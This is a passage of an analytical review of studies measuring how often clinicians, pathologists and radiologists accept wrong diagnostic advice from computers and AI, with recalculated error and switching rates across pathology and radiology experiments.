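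For this analysis, the researchers dropped the 25% cutoff and counted an estimate as wrong if it missed the reference by more than five percentage points. In 216 of the 560 assisted reads, the final estimate was wrong by this standard, and the participant's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate were all too high or all too low. In those reads, the closer the AI's estimate was to the participant's first estimate, the closer the final estimate was to the AI's.

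A reader who always moves 40% of the way toward the AI's estimate will finish close to it if she starts close to it, so finishing close is not by itself evidence that agreement made people more trusting. Rosbach and colleagues recognized this and compared two groups of reads on which both of the participant's estimates were wrong. The AI was wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of the first estimate in 78 reads, and more than 15 points away in the other 139.

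When the AI's estimate was close to the participant's own, the AI's had a weight of 0.60 and the participant's had 0.25. When the two were far apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Participants' average confidence was also higher when the AI was close, at 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24. The researchers conclude that people trust an AI more when it repeats their own mistake.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. When two estimates are within 15 points of each other, it is hard to tell from a regression which one the final answer followed, so the weights for the 78 reads are imprecise. The AI's weight was 0.17 higher than in the other group, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.18 (calculated here from the published errors, treating the groups as independent), so the gap could easily be due to chance. The difference in confidence is easier to accept, although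 the researchers did not test it, and it may arise simply because patches on which the AI and the reader nearly agree look straightforward.

Shared mistakes were common, whether or not they increased anyone's trust. The 78 reads with shared mistakes make up 14% of the total, twice the share of negative consultations. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a six-point error is minor on most patches and a read can belong to both groups. For example, on a patch with 10% tumor cells, a reader's first estimate of 20% and the AI's estimate of 30% are both wrong by more than five points, but only the AI's is on the wrong side of 25%.

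In other tasks, most errors may be wrong answers that the AI confirmed. Rosbach and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rosenbacke in which physicians used an AI to judge the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none changed a wrong answer that the AI had confirmed, and these mistakes made up two-thirds of all errors. Some of these physicians would have made the same mistake without the AI, but its agreement gave them no reason to recheck their answer.

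## Where the 6 to 11% comparison range comes from

The 6–11% range that Rosbach and colleagues compare with their 7% comes from a review by Goddard and colleagues (online 2011, print 2012). The figures are the lowest and highest results of four studies from 1999 to 2006. Clinicians used programs that suggested diagnoses in two of the studies and looked up answers in electronic reference sources in the other two. None of the four involved tissue slides, so the fact that 7% falls within the range is weak evidence that clinicians across medicine accept wrong computer advice at a similar rate.

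### The four studies behind the range

The oldest of the four is a 1999 study by Friedman and colleagues, in which clinicians diagnosed cases before and after consulting one of two diagnostic programs. According to Goddard, clinicians dropped the correct diagnosis after the consultation in 6% of cases and added it in another 12%. *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision support system* (Berner, Maisiak and colleagues, 2003) points out that some participants may have overlooked or misunderstood correct output, so the 6% doesn't show how often the programs misled clinicians.

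Berner and colleagues ran the second study, with 70 internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training). Each resident read four difficult cases on paper, listed the possible diagnoses, consulted a program called Quick Medical Reference and then revised the list. The list could hold up to 20 diagnoses, and the researchers scored it as correct if the right disease was anywhere on it. A consultation therefore counted as negative if the resident removed the right disease from the list, even from 15th place, but not if the disease stayed in 15th place below 14 wrong suggestions. Goddard reports 21 negative consultations in the 272 cases analyzed, or 8%.

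The residents also influenced the advice they received, whereas everyone in the tumor cell experiment received the same advice. The residents could use the program however they liked, and the researchers had chosen cases in which a skillful user would get the right disease into the program's top 20 suggestions. Residents who had already thought of the right disease were more likely to get the program to display it prominently.

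The remaining two studies tested information searches. In 2005, Westbrook and colleagues had 75 clinicians answer clinical questions before and after using an online search system, and 7% of 557 answers went from right to wrong. McKibbon and Fridsma (2006) let physicians choose their own electronic resources for answering simulated clinical questions, and Goddard gives their rate as 11%. A physician in either study could have found an outdated article or misread a good one, but no software had proposed an answer for her to accept. Without these two studies, the range would narrow to 6–8% and would depend on two diagnostic programs from more than 20 years ago.

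Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge some of these differences in their 2026 paper, noting that the older studies include none from pathology and mostly concern tasks without images. But they still present the 6–11% as "acceptance rates", which could suggest that clinicians accepted 6–11% of the wrong advice they received. All four percentages are actually shares of all cases, including those in which the tool was right or gave no advice.

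### A prescribing experiment with a known error rate

Goddard found that researchers mostly reported negative consultations in passing and rarely stated how often the software was wrong. In her own prescribing experiment, the simulated advice was set to be wrong in 6 of the 20 written patient scenarios. The 26 British general practitioners who took part had an average of 16 years' clinical experience.

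Overall, the advice raised the share of correct prescriptions from 50% to 58%. The doctors changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 68 cases and a right one to a wrong one in 27. They were right both before and after the advice in 235 cases and wrong both times in 190. The 27 negative consultations came from 15 of the 26 doctors and made up 5.2% of all decisions, or 17.3% of decisions made with wrong advice.

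The 17.3% that Goddard describes as the share of incorrect advice the doctors followed is better understood as a minimum. In another 22 cases (calculated from her totals), the doctors changed their prescription without making a right one wrong or a wrong one right. In some of these, they may have replaced one wrong drug with the wrong drug that the program advised.

The doctors seem to have had difficulty telling good advice from bad. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 18.7% of the 364 decisions with correct advice (calculated here), almost the same as the 17.3% of decisions with wrong advice in which they switched from right to wrong. Goddard reached a similar conclusion by comparing the share of harmful changes with the share of wrong advice. Of the 95 changes between right and wrong answers, 28% were harmful, which is close to the 30% of advice that was wrong.

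Her rate of 5.2% is just below the 6–11% range only because of how often she chose to make the advice wrong. With the same doctors, the rate would have been about 6% if the advice had been wrong in 7 of the 20 scenarios, and 11% if it had been wrong in 13 (both rates calculated for this report).

### Why the match with 7% means little

The rate also depends on what share of the answers are right at the start. In Westbrook's study, the clinicians answered only 29% of the questions correctly before they searched, so the 7% means they lost about a quarter of their right answers. Goddard's doctors started with 262 right answers and lost 27 of them, or 10%. Westbrook's clinicians therefore lost their right answers more than twice as often (calculated here from Goddard's figures), even though the two rates per case, 7% and 5%, are similar.

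Similar rates of harm also don't imply a similar overall effect. Friedman's participants made two helpful changes for every harmful one, and Goddard's doctors made two and a half. But in the tumor cell experiment, harmful switches across the 25% cutoff outnumbered helpful ones, 38 to 29. A laboratory deciding whether to use a program would want to know about this difference, which the harmful rate alone doesn't show.

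The studies are also so small that two of their estimates could easily agree even if the true rates differed by a factor of two. Berner's 21 cases in 272 have a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 11% (calculated here, treating the cases as independent), which covers the entire comparison range. The interval for the tumor cell experiment is even wider.

The rate could still be stable across medicine, but the four studies behind the range don't include the numbers needed to compare switching rates. In the two search studies, it is not clear what would count as an error by the tool.

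### The 26% increase in wrong decisions

Goddard's other widely cited result, a 26% increase in the risk of a wrong decision, comes from her pooled analysis of four trials. None of them contributed to the 6–11% range. In three of the trials, doctors interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs). Half of Hillson's participants received a computer-generated report with each ECG, and the other half received the same ECGs alone. Tsai's and Southern's trials made similar comparisons.

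The fourth study, by Sowan, fits less well. Nurses checked children's drug infusions against either computer-generated or handwritten orders, and the researchers recorded whether the nurses noticed medication errors. The computer's role was to present the order, so the study is closer to a test of two formats than a test of wrong advice.

The table gives the share of wrong decisions in each trial. The risk ratio is the share with computer output divided by the share without it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The last column estimates the net switching rate, which is the additional errors as a share of the decisions that would have been right without the computer. It was calculated here from Goddard's counts.

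| Trial | Wrong with computer output | Wrong without it | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Net switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson, 1995 | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 (1.02–1.51) | 57% |
| Tsai, 2003 | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 (0.96–1.48) | 15% |
| Sowan, 2006 | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 (0.92–1.87) | 21% |
| Southern, 2009 | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 (1.05–2.37) | 20% |

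The pooled risk ratio across the four trials is 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so the increase in risk could plausibly be between 11% and 44%. Only two of the trials show a clear effect on their own.

Goddard's thesis is inconsistent about Southern's trial. The text gives 49 wrong interpretations without the computer and 56 with it, but the pooled analysis uses 25 and 45. The totals in that analysis, 98 and 112, are twice 49 and 56, so the numbers in the text are probably the sizes of the two groups of doctors. The discrepancy matters little for the pooled result, because leaving out Southern's trial would give a ratio of 1.23, with an interval of about 1.1 to 1.4 (calculated here).

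The 26% is the pooled increase in the risk of a wrong decision, not the share of wrong advice that people accept. In Hillson's trial, the risk ratio is lower than the pooled one, but the net switching rate is by far the highest in the table. Participants got 70% of these decisions wrong even without the computer's report, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.43 even if they had got every decision wrong with it. The switching rate of 57% points to a much larger effect than the 26% does, but it is very imprecise because only 17 decisions in the group without reports were right.

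The ratio is also hard to apply to pathology. Suppose pathologists working alone miss 5% of tumors of a certain kind. If wrong advice multiplies errors by 1.26, they will miss 6.3% of these tumors when the AI misses them too. If it adds 12 percentage points, as it did on average in the trials, they will miss 17%. We can't tell from the trials which is more realistic, because participants without the computer were wrong on 26% to 70% of the decisions.

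Later authors have sometimes given the wrong source for the 26%. Rosbach and colleagues credit it to Lyell and Coiera (2017), *Automation bias and verification complexity*, but the calculation is Goddard's. She set it out in her 2012 thesis with the counts from each trial, after she and her colleagues had already reported the result in their review. Lyell and Coiera reviewed the subject again in 2017 and found large discrepancies in how researchers reported automation bias. They also found that few studies tested it against a control condition.

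### A quarter of misread electrocardiograms

In an observational study of patient care, Bogun and colleagues examined what happened when ECG software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that doctors often treat with blood-thinning drugs. According to *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023), clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in one-quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm or blood-thinning drugs.

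Bogun's figure of one quarter is much higher than 6–11% mainly because it is a share of only the ECGs the software misread. If the software were wrong on one in five of the ECGs it labeled as atrial fibrillation (a rate made up for illustration), the uncorrected errors would make up 5% of the labeled ECGs, slightly below the range.

The quarter in Bogun's study is a final error rate, so it also includes doctors who would have made the same mistake without the software. Rosbach and colleagues list the study among those that measured negative consultations, but in ordinary care nobody records what a doctor thought before seeing the computer's reading. The final error rate in Goddard's pooled trials is 54%, so by that standard Bogun's clinicians caught a large share of the errors. They may have had easier ECGs than the trial participants, or useful information about the patient.

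These errors were false positives, so the result doesn't measure how often people accept a reading that misses heart disease. It does show that people also accept false alarms, with consequences for patients. A printed diagnosis of atrial fibrillation is harder to check than an outlined gland, because the reader has to check the rhythm across the whole recording.

### Newer reviews and experiments

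No newer review appears to have updated the 6–11% range. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 57 studies, 10 of which described over-reliance or related biases. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that analyzed correct and incorrect AI advice separately. Wrong advice often made diagnoses less accurate, although in some of the studies people agreed with it less often than with correct advice. Separating the two kinds of advice improves on the studies behind the old range because it lets researchers calculate a rate per AI error.

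The newer experiments that report how often people accept wrong AI advice found rates much higher than 11%. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting these less on average than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists judging images relied little on AI advice overall. The difference may come from the profession, the task or the difficulty of checking the advice.

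*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomized experiment that resembles Goddard's pooled trials. An AI produced a diagnosis during each simulated consultation, but physicians saw it in only one of the two conditions. When the AI was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see its suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they could not. Physicians in those 19 consultations could not have been following the AI, so a large part of the 57% may be mistakes that people and software tend to share.

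The difference of about 16 percentage points is similar to the 12 points in the older trials, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The AI was also wrong in different consultations in the two conditions, so the physicians did not face exactly the same errors. The additional errors amount to 6% of all 140 consultations in which physicians saw the AI's suggestions (calculated here). The same experiment can therefore yield a rate of 57% or 6%, the bottom of the old range, depending on how the rate is calculated.

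## Pathologists shown a missed cancer or a wrong diagnosis

The most direct evidence on missed cancers comes from the larynx study that Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues published in August 2025. The AI program gave six invasive carcinomas a less serious label, and eight pathologists read each of these slides twice, once with the label and once without it. With the label, they missed the carcinoma in 40% of reads. In about three-quarters of those misses, the same pathologist apparently also missed the carcinoma without the label. The remaining misses, which the AI may have caused, make up 0.5% of all assisted reads in the study.

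### Six carcinomas with the wrong label

The pathologists came from different French hospitals, and three specialized in head and neck pathology. The researchers randomly assigned each one to start with either the assisted or the unaided reads and left at least two weeks between rounds. They renamed the slides so that nobody could match the second round to the first. The pathologists had no patient information in either round. They received a video tutorial and a written guide before they started.

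The program's developers first described it in 2023. They trained it on 1,949 slides from a single Paris hospital, which also supplied the test slides. Of the 115 test slides, 39 contained invasive carcinoma, and the program recognized 33 of these (both calculated from the published figures). Its miss rate of 15% is high for software that detects cancer, but telling carcinoma from high-grade dysplasia is harder than telling it from normal tissue. Dysplasia can closely resemble carcinoma, and pathologists have no special stain to separate them.

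The pathologists made 312 assisted reads of carcinoma slides and missed the carcinoma in 35 of them. In 19 of these reads, all on six slides, the program had missed it too. In another 15, the program had correctly labeled the slide as carcinoma, but the pathologist reported high-grade dysplasia. The paper doesn't account for the remaining read.

The AI probably caused far fewer errors than the 19 shared misses that Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues call "induced errors". Pathologists also missed the carcinoma on two of the six slides when they read them without the AI. For the other four slides, the paper reports correct unaided diagnoses in "5 slides reviewed", which most likely means five of the 19 reads. If so, in the other 14 reads the pathologist missed the carcinoma both with and without the AI.

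The slides were difficult for people as well as software. On several, the tissue had been cut at a slant, which makes it hard to see whether tumor cells have grown into the layer below. Another slide contained crushed tissue, and another showed the carcinoma under a normal-looking surface.

Pathologists who got these slides wrong did not always adopt the AI's label. One specialist rejected the label "low-grade dysplasia" and chose high-grade dysplasia, which was still wrong but closer to the correct diagnosis. Another accepted the AI's label of high-grade dysplasia. Two less experienced or non-specialist pathologists made the mistakes that would probably have the worst consequences, accepting labels of low-grade dysplasia or no dysplasia.

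### From 40% to 0.5%

Eight pathologists read the six slides, so they made 48 reads with a false negative on the screen. The same answers give five different rates, all calculated here from the published counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final error rate on the AI's misses | 19 of 48 reads | 40% |
| Switching rate | 5 of at most 34 eligible reads | At least 15% |
| Rate per AI miss | 5 of 48 reads | 10% |
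| Rate per carcinoma read | 5 of 312 reads | 1.6% |
| Rate per assisted read | 5 of 920 reads | 0.5% |

The switching rate is a minimum because the paper doesn't give the number of eligible reads. The pathologists recognized the carcinoma in 29 of the 48 reads despite the wrong label. If they had also recognized it unaided in all 29, those reads and the five lost diagnoses would make 34 eligible reads. If they had missed it unaided in some of the 29, there would be fewer eligible reads and the switching rate would be higher.

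The 40% measures how often a cancer goes unreported after the AI has missed it. The 10% and the switching rate each measure how often the AI's mistake led pathologists to get a diagnosis wrong that they would otherwise have got right. The 1.6% and 0.5% apply only to this program and this test set.

The 0.5% and the 7% from the tumor cell experiment are both rates per assisted read, but the 0.5% counts only lost diagnoses of carcinoma. The program also mislabeled 35 slides without carcinoma (calculated from its published sensitivity for each type of lesion), usually by confusing normal tissue and the two grades of dysplasia with one another. Pathologists may have given up correct answers on those slides too, and a count of all negative consultations would include those lost answers.

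These rates are imprecise because they come from only six slides. Treating the 48 reads as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of about 27% to 54% for the final error rate and about 5% to 22% for the rate per AI miss (both calculated for this report). The real uncertainty is greater because six other carcinomas could have been much easier or harder to recognize.

Chance reversal could account for all five lost diagnoses. At the 15% reversal rate from the melanoma slides, 34 eligible reads would produce about five changes from right to wrong without any AI (calculated here). The larynx slides were probably at least as hard, since the software and many of the readers had misread them. The study did not include repeated unaided reads, which would be needed to rule out chance.

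### Lost and gained diagnoses

The AI helped the pathologists find more carcinomas overall. Their sensitivity, the share of carcinomas they recognized, rose from 82.7% unaided to 88.8% with the AI, so missed reads fell from about 54 to 35 (calculated here). The researchers report a p-value of 0.029 for this increase, but they tested only for an improvement. A test for a change in either direction would give about 0.06, so the evidence for the gain is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

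The table separates the slides the AI got right from those it got wrong, to show where the change came from. It assumes that the pathologists were right without the AI on all 29 of the reads described above, so it shows the most harm the AI could have done on the six slides, given the counts. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| Carcinoma slides | Reads | Missed unaided | Missed with the AI |
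|---|---|---|---|
| AI missed the carcinoma (6 slides) | 48 | 14 | 19 |
| AI recognized the carcinoma (33 slides) | 264 | 40 | 16 |
| All carcinomas | 312 | 54 | 35 |

On this assumption, the AI's wrong labels added five misses and its correct labels prevented 24. The 16 in the second row is 35 minus 19, and includes the read that the paper doesn't account for.

In 15 reads, pathologists missed a cancer by overruling the AI's correct carcinoma label and reporting high-grade dysplasia. That was three times the number of cancers they missed by giving up a correct diagnosis. Training that only teaches pathologists to distrust the software could lead them to overrule correct labels more often and miss more cancers this way.

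The balance would differ with another program or laboratory. If the program had missed twice as many carcinomas, it would have had fewer chances to help pathologists and more to mislead them. The researchers counted all misses equally, although a patient whose carcinoma is reported as high-grade dysplasia is likely to receive closer attention than one whose biopsy is reported as normal.

### What the low confidence scores achieved

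The labels on all six missed carcinomas had low scores, which correctly marked them as unreliable. Slides with low scores were also harder for people. The researchers measured agreement with the reference diagnosis using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the unaided reads, when nobody could see the scores, kappa was 0.73 on slides with high scores and 0.52 on slides with low scores.

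With the AI, kappa rose to 0.81 on the high-score slides but stayed almost the same, at 0.53, on the low-score slides. On average, then, the low-score labels neither helped nor harmed the pathologists measurably. But this average covers all four diagnoses, so it can hide a few missed carcinomas.

It is unclear whether the low scores protected anyone. Pathologists may have trusted those labels less because of the warning, or the labels may have been too inaccurate to help. Finding out would have required another group that saw the labels without the scores. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues believe the non-specialists disregarded the scores, and suggest a pop-up alert to make low scores harder to overlook.

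If an alert had only made pathologists ignore the label and give their unaided answers on the six slides, it would have prevented five of the 19 missed diagnoses and left the other 14 (calculated here). To catch those 14, a low score from the program would have to lead to a further step, such as a second opinion or more sections of the tissue. That could be worthwhile for a few slides a day, but not if the program gives low scores to a large share of the workload.

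The program's score was high in 12 of the 15 reads in which pathologists overruled its correct label of carcinoma. Following every high score would have prevented those 12 misses, but it would also have led to overdiagnosis, because two of the high-grade dysplasias that the program labeled as carcinoma had high scores.

### Two liver cancers confused

An earlier experiment found a larger effect, although the mistake was a wrong type of cancer rather than a missed one. Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer*, asked 11 pathologists at Stanford to distinguish between the two most common cancers that start in the liver: hepatocellular carcinoma, which arises from the liver's own cells, and cholangiocarcinoma, which arises from the bile ducts. A transplant is an accepted treatment for the first but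 often unsuitable for the second, so confusing them can lead to the wrong treatment.

The pathologists read 80 slides, 40 of each cancer, in two sessions at least two weeks apart. They had the AI's help on half the slides in the first session and on the other half in the second. For an assisted read, the pathologist chose one or more areas of the tumor and uploaded them to a web page. The program returned a probability for each cancer and a heatmap, and the pathologist then recorded a diagnosis.

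Average accuracy was 89.8% without the AI and 91.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But that average includes cases where correct advice greatly raised accuracy and cases where wrong advice greatly lowered it. The table shows accuracy by tumor grade. Grade 3 tumors have lost most of the features of the tissue they came from and are the hardest to classify.

| Tumor grade | Unaided | AI correct | AI wrong |
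|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1 and 2 | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| Grade 3 | 76.0% | 94.7% | 31.0% |

Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50% accuracy. Pathologists who saw wrong advice on grade 3 tumors scored below 50%, so many must have followed it. Compared with their unaided accuracy, they lost up to 59% of their correct answers on these tumors and up to 29% on the easier ones (both calculated here). The true losses may be smaller, because the unaided figures include all slides of the same grade, and the slides the AI got wrong may have been harder than average.

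Kiani and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using only the cases in which the AI was wrong. Pathologists made 139 assisted reads of these cases, and the published confidence intervals imply that about 60, or 43%, ended in a wrong diagnosis (reconstructed here). The pathologists' odds of a correct answer were about a quarter of their odds without the AI. That suggests an accuracy of roughly 84% on these cases unaided, compared with 57% with the wrong advice, which gives an excess error rate of about 27 percentage points and a net switching rate of about a third (all estimated here).

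The final error rate of 43% is close to the 40% in the larynx study, but the AI seems to have influenced the liver diagnoses much more. In the larynx study, the excess error rate was at most 10 points, since no more than five of the 48 reads got worse. Most of the pathologists who missed those carcinomas would have missed them anyway, whereas most of those who gave a wrong liver diagnosis after wrong advice would probably have been right without it.

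The number of possible diagnoses may explain part of the difference. In the liver study, a pathologist who doubted that a tumor was hepatocellular carcinoma had only one alternative, the same one that wrong advice suggested. A pathologist in the larynx study who rejected a label of low-grade dysplasia still had three diagnoses to choose from. The larynx program also marked its six worst mistakes as uncertain, though it is unclear how much that helped.

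Kiani's program may also have exaggerated the effect because it analyzed only the areas that a pathologist uploaded, so it could be right for one pathologist and wrong for another on the same slide. If a pathologist concentrated on an unrepresentative part of the tumor, that choice could lead both her and the program to the wrong diagnosis. If she had looked elsewhere in her unaided read and got it right, the analysis would count the error as harm from the AI's advice, although she might have made it without the AI.

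Even so, an unlucky choice of area is unlikely to explain all of such a sharp fall in the odds, and Kiani and colleagues report that the effect held at every level of experience. In practice, a pathologist would also have the patient's history and could order stains that help distinguish the two cancers, which would correct some of the mistakes before treatment.

Averaged over all 880 assisted reads, the estimated harm is about 4% (calculated here). Kiani and colleagues published their results file, so other researchers can count exactly how many right answers became wrong. Wrong advice also caused harm in the later tumor cell and larynx studies, but neither repeated this comparison, and the program is now more than six years old.

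### Prostate biopsies and the option to defer

In 2021, Paige Prostate became the first AI system for pathology authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It classifies prostate biopsy slides as suspicious or not suspicious, and on each suspicious slide it marks the single point most likely to be cancer. On the others, the viewer displays "Not Suspicious for Cancer - Area of Interest Not Available". The pathologist is supposed to examine the whole slide and make a diagnosis before turning the program on. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN200080)* adds that the final diagnosis should not be based solely on the program's output.

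The main reader study is earlier work by the company that makes the program. In *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains*, Raciti, Sue and colleagues (2023) had 16 pathologists (18 according to the abstract) read 610 slides, of which 190 contained cancer or tissue suspicious for it. Each pathologist read a slide unaided, recorded an answer and immediately reread the slide with the AI's result. The possible answers were cancer, no cancer and "defer for more information", for example to order a special stain or ask a colleague.

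The researchers counted a deferral as correct because they reasoned that the extra tests would most likely have led to the right diagnosis. On that basis, sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6%. The program missed five of the 190 slides. Four contained glands that the experts had called suspicious without firmly diagnosing cancer, and the fifth had a tumor 0.2 millimeters long beside a nerve. With 16 readers, those five slides gave 80 reads with a false negative from the AI (calculated here).

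None of the pathologists changed from "cancer" to "no cancer" on those five slides. Only four such changes occurred in the study, each by a different pathologist and on a slide the AI had correctly flagged. Raciti and colleagues think the pathologists probably entered the wrong answer by accident. In one of the four cases, though, the AI had marked the wrong place on the slide, so the pathologist may have checked that spot, found no cancer and dismissed the warning.

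A false negative can also do harm by leading a pathologist to skip further tests. Suppose she is unsure about a few small glands and defers the diagnosis. When the program flags nothing suspicious, she changes her answer to "no cancer", and nobody orders the stain that would have revealed the tumor. She hadn't diagnosed cancer before seeing the AI's result, but without the AI the patient would probably have received the right diagnosis.

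The paper doesn't report how often this happened after an AI miss, but the published counts allow an estimate. Pathologists changed a correct answer or a deferral to a wrong answer 54 times. Fifteen of these changes were from "no cancer" to "cancer" and four were from "cancer" to "no cancer", so the other 35 started as deferrals. Some of those deferrals became missed cancers, and the rest became false diagnoses of cancer.

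The FDA's review breaks down the deferrals on 527 of the same slides. In its tables, which the medical software company Innolitics has republished, eight deferrals became "no cancer" on slides with cancer and 18 became "cancer" on benign slides (counts converted here from averages per reader). Across all 610 slides, then, between eight and 17 deferrals became missed cancers.

The text of Raciti and colleagues' paper implies that 46 of the 54 harmful changes followed a wrong AI result, but a figure caption implies that only eight did. The text is more likely to be right, because wrong AI results preceded 12 of the changes from "no cancer" to "cancer" alone, which is more than eight. If 46 is correct, all but one of the 35 deferrals that went wrong followed a wrong AI result. In that case, between seven and 17 deferrals became missed cancers after an AI miss, or about 9% to 21% of the 80 reads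 (calculated here).

That range includes the 10% from the larynx study, but pathologists in that study gave up a diagnosis of cancer, whereas those in the prostate study gave up further tests. The prostate pathologists also saw the AI's result only after they had finished searching, so their study mostly excludes omission errors.

Across all slides with cancer in the FDA's subset, the AI's harm was small compared with its benefit. The 16 pathologists made 2,736 reads of these slides. With the AI, they changed 12 reads (0.4%) to "no cancer" and 213 from "no cancer" to another answer (all calculated here from the tables that Innolitics republished). Most of the 213 became deferrals rather than diagnoses of cancer. The 0.4% is far lower than the rates on slides where the AI missed the cancer, mainly because the AI was right on nearly all the slides counted here.

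The test set was harder than routine work because about half of the cancers were half a millimeter or smaller. Patients also have many biopsy samples, and a cancer that a pathologist misses in one may be obvious in another. The FDA therefore expected the benefit per patient to be substantially lower than the 7.3-point gain in sensitivity it calculated per slide. By the same reasoning, the harm per patient would also be lower than the harm per slide. When the FDA announced the authorization, it named false negatives as a risk and relied on the pathologist's own evaluation to limit it.

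Paige paid for the study and employed most of the researchers, which is a reason to check the study's interpretation carefully, especially its description of the program's effect on harmful changes. But the published counts are detailed enough to show both harm and benefit.

### Why many reader studies give no acceptance rate

An increase in average sensitivity doesn't show how pathologists responded to the AI's misses. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sensitivity of three pathologists rose from 74% to 90% in an earlier study of a prototype of Paige Prostate, published in 2020. If an AI misses 4% of cancers, pathologists would be shown a false negative in 40 of every 1,000 reads of cancer slides. Pathologists with a sensitivity of 90% would miss the cancer in 100 of those 1,000 reads, and the 100 could include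 all of the 40 or none of them.

The same problem affects an earlier study by Steiner and colleagues (2018), in which pathologists looked for breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Raciti and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI helps pathologists find more metastases, particularly small ones. But pathologists could find more of the metastases that the AI flags while missing more of those it doesn't. Calculating an acceptance rate would require the number of metastases the AI missed and the pathologists' answers on each, with and without the AI.

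Combining answers can also hide changes in diagnosis. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues criticize an earlier study of stomach biopsies by Ba and colleagues (2022) for grouping "malignant" with "possibly malignant" and "benign" with "possibly benign". If a pathologist changed a diagnosis from "malignant" to "possibly malignant" because of a wrong AI result, the analysis would record no change.

Another difficulty is that accurate software produces few misses to study. In an earlier independent test, da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2021) ran Paige Prostate on 600 biopsy samples from 100 consecutive patients and found a sensitivity of 99% (*Independent real-world application of a clinical-grade automated prostate cancer detection system*). At that rate, researchers would need about 1,000 samples with cancer to collect ten that the program misses (calculated here).

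Newer reviews still tend to emphasize the overall gain. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* (2026) cites the roughly 70% reduction in false negatives from the 2023 Paige study and a pooled sensitivity of 96% from a meta-analysis. If 96% is typical, a study would need about 250 cancer slides to include ten AI misses (calculated here). That is feasible, particularly if researchers run the program on a large archive and then choose slides it missed. They would have to mix these with enough ordinary slides, with and without cancer, that pathologists didn't learn to expect the AI to be wrong.

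## Radiology experiments in which the AI calls disease normal

In three radiology experiments, readers missed cancers more often, by 18 to 32 percentage points (calculated here from the published rates), when software had failed to flag them. The researchers either planted the software's misses or deliberately collected them, so these experiments test false negatives more directly than the pathology studies do.

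### What carries over to pathology

Radiologists reading scans and pathologists reading biopsies both search for a small abnormality that is often absent. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes, standard reading detected 5 cancers per 1,000 women. Pathologists find cancer much more often because most biopsies follow a suspicious finding, but a slide with a small tumor is still mostly benign tissue. In both specialties, the software acts as a second reader, and its result may appear before the person has finished looking.

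A screening mammogram consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast, and an experienced reader can finish a case in about half a minute. A digital slide is far larger, and at high magnification a pathologist sees only a small part of it at a time. If a "benign" label reassures her, she can skip more of the image than a radiologist could, so omission errors could be more frequent in pathology.

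Pathologists can also resolve doubt by ordering a special stain or more sections of the same tissue. In the radiology experiments, readers decided only whether a patient needed further tests. A missed cancer in these experiments is therefore more like the deferrals that turned into "no cancer" in the prostate study than like a wrong final diagnosis.

### Four lung cancers labeled "Normal"

The chest X-ray experiment was done earlier, between 2020 and 2022. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists with 1 to 14 years' experience to read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer. The radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

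The radiologists believed they were evaluating several AI programs, but no program existed. One of the researchers had chosen a label of "Normal" or "Abnormal" for every X-ray. Twelve labels were wrong, with four cancers labeled "Normal" and eight normal X-rays labeled "Abnormal". Each label appeared in the corner of the image, and the experimenter also read it aloud over a video call.

Each radiologist read the same X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. The first session had no AI. In one of the next two, the radiologists were told that the AI's results would stay on file, and in the other that the researchers would delete them. The order of the two varied. In the last session, the results stayed on file and a box marked the suspicious region on every X-ray labeled "Abnormal". The table gives the error rates on the 12 X-rays with wrong labels, with 95% confidence intervals.

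| Condition | Cancers missed (4 X-rays labeled "Normal") | Unneeded follow-up (8 X-rays labeled "Abnormal") |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) |
| Result kept, box | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) |

All three increases in missed cancers were statistically significant. The increases in unneeded follow-up were also significant, except in the session with the box (p = 0.052).

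The researchers left out one radiologist, who had guessed that the experiment might be about their own behavior. Each figure for missed cancers is based on only 20 reads, from five radiologists and four X-rays. The percentages come from a statistical model, but they correspond to about seven misses when the results stayed on file, five when the researchers said they would delete them, four with the box, and one or none without AI (converted here).

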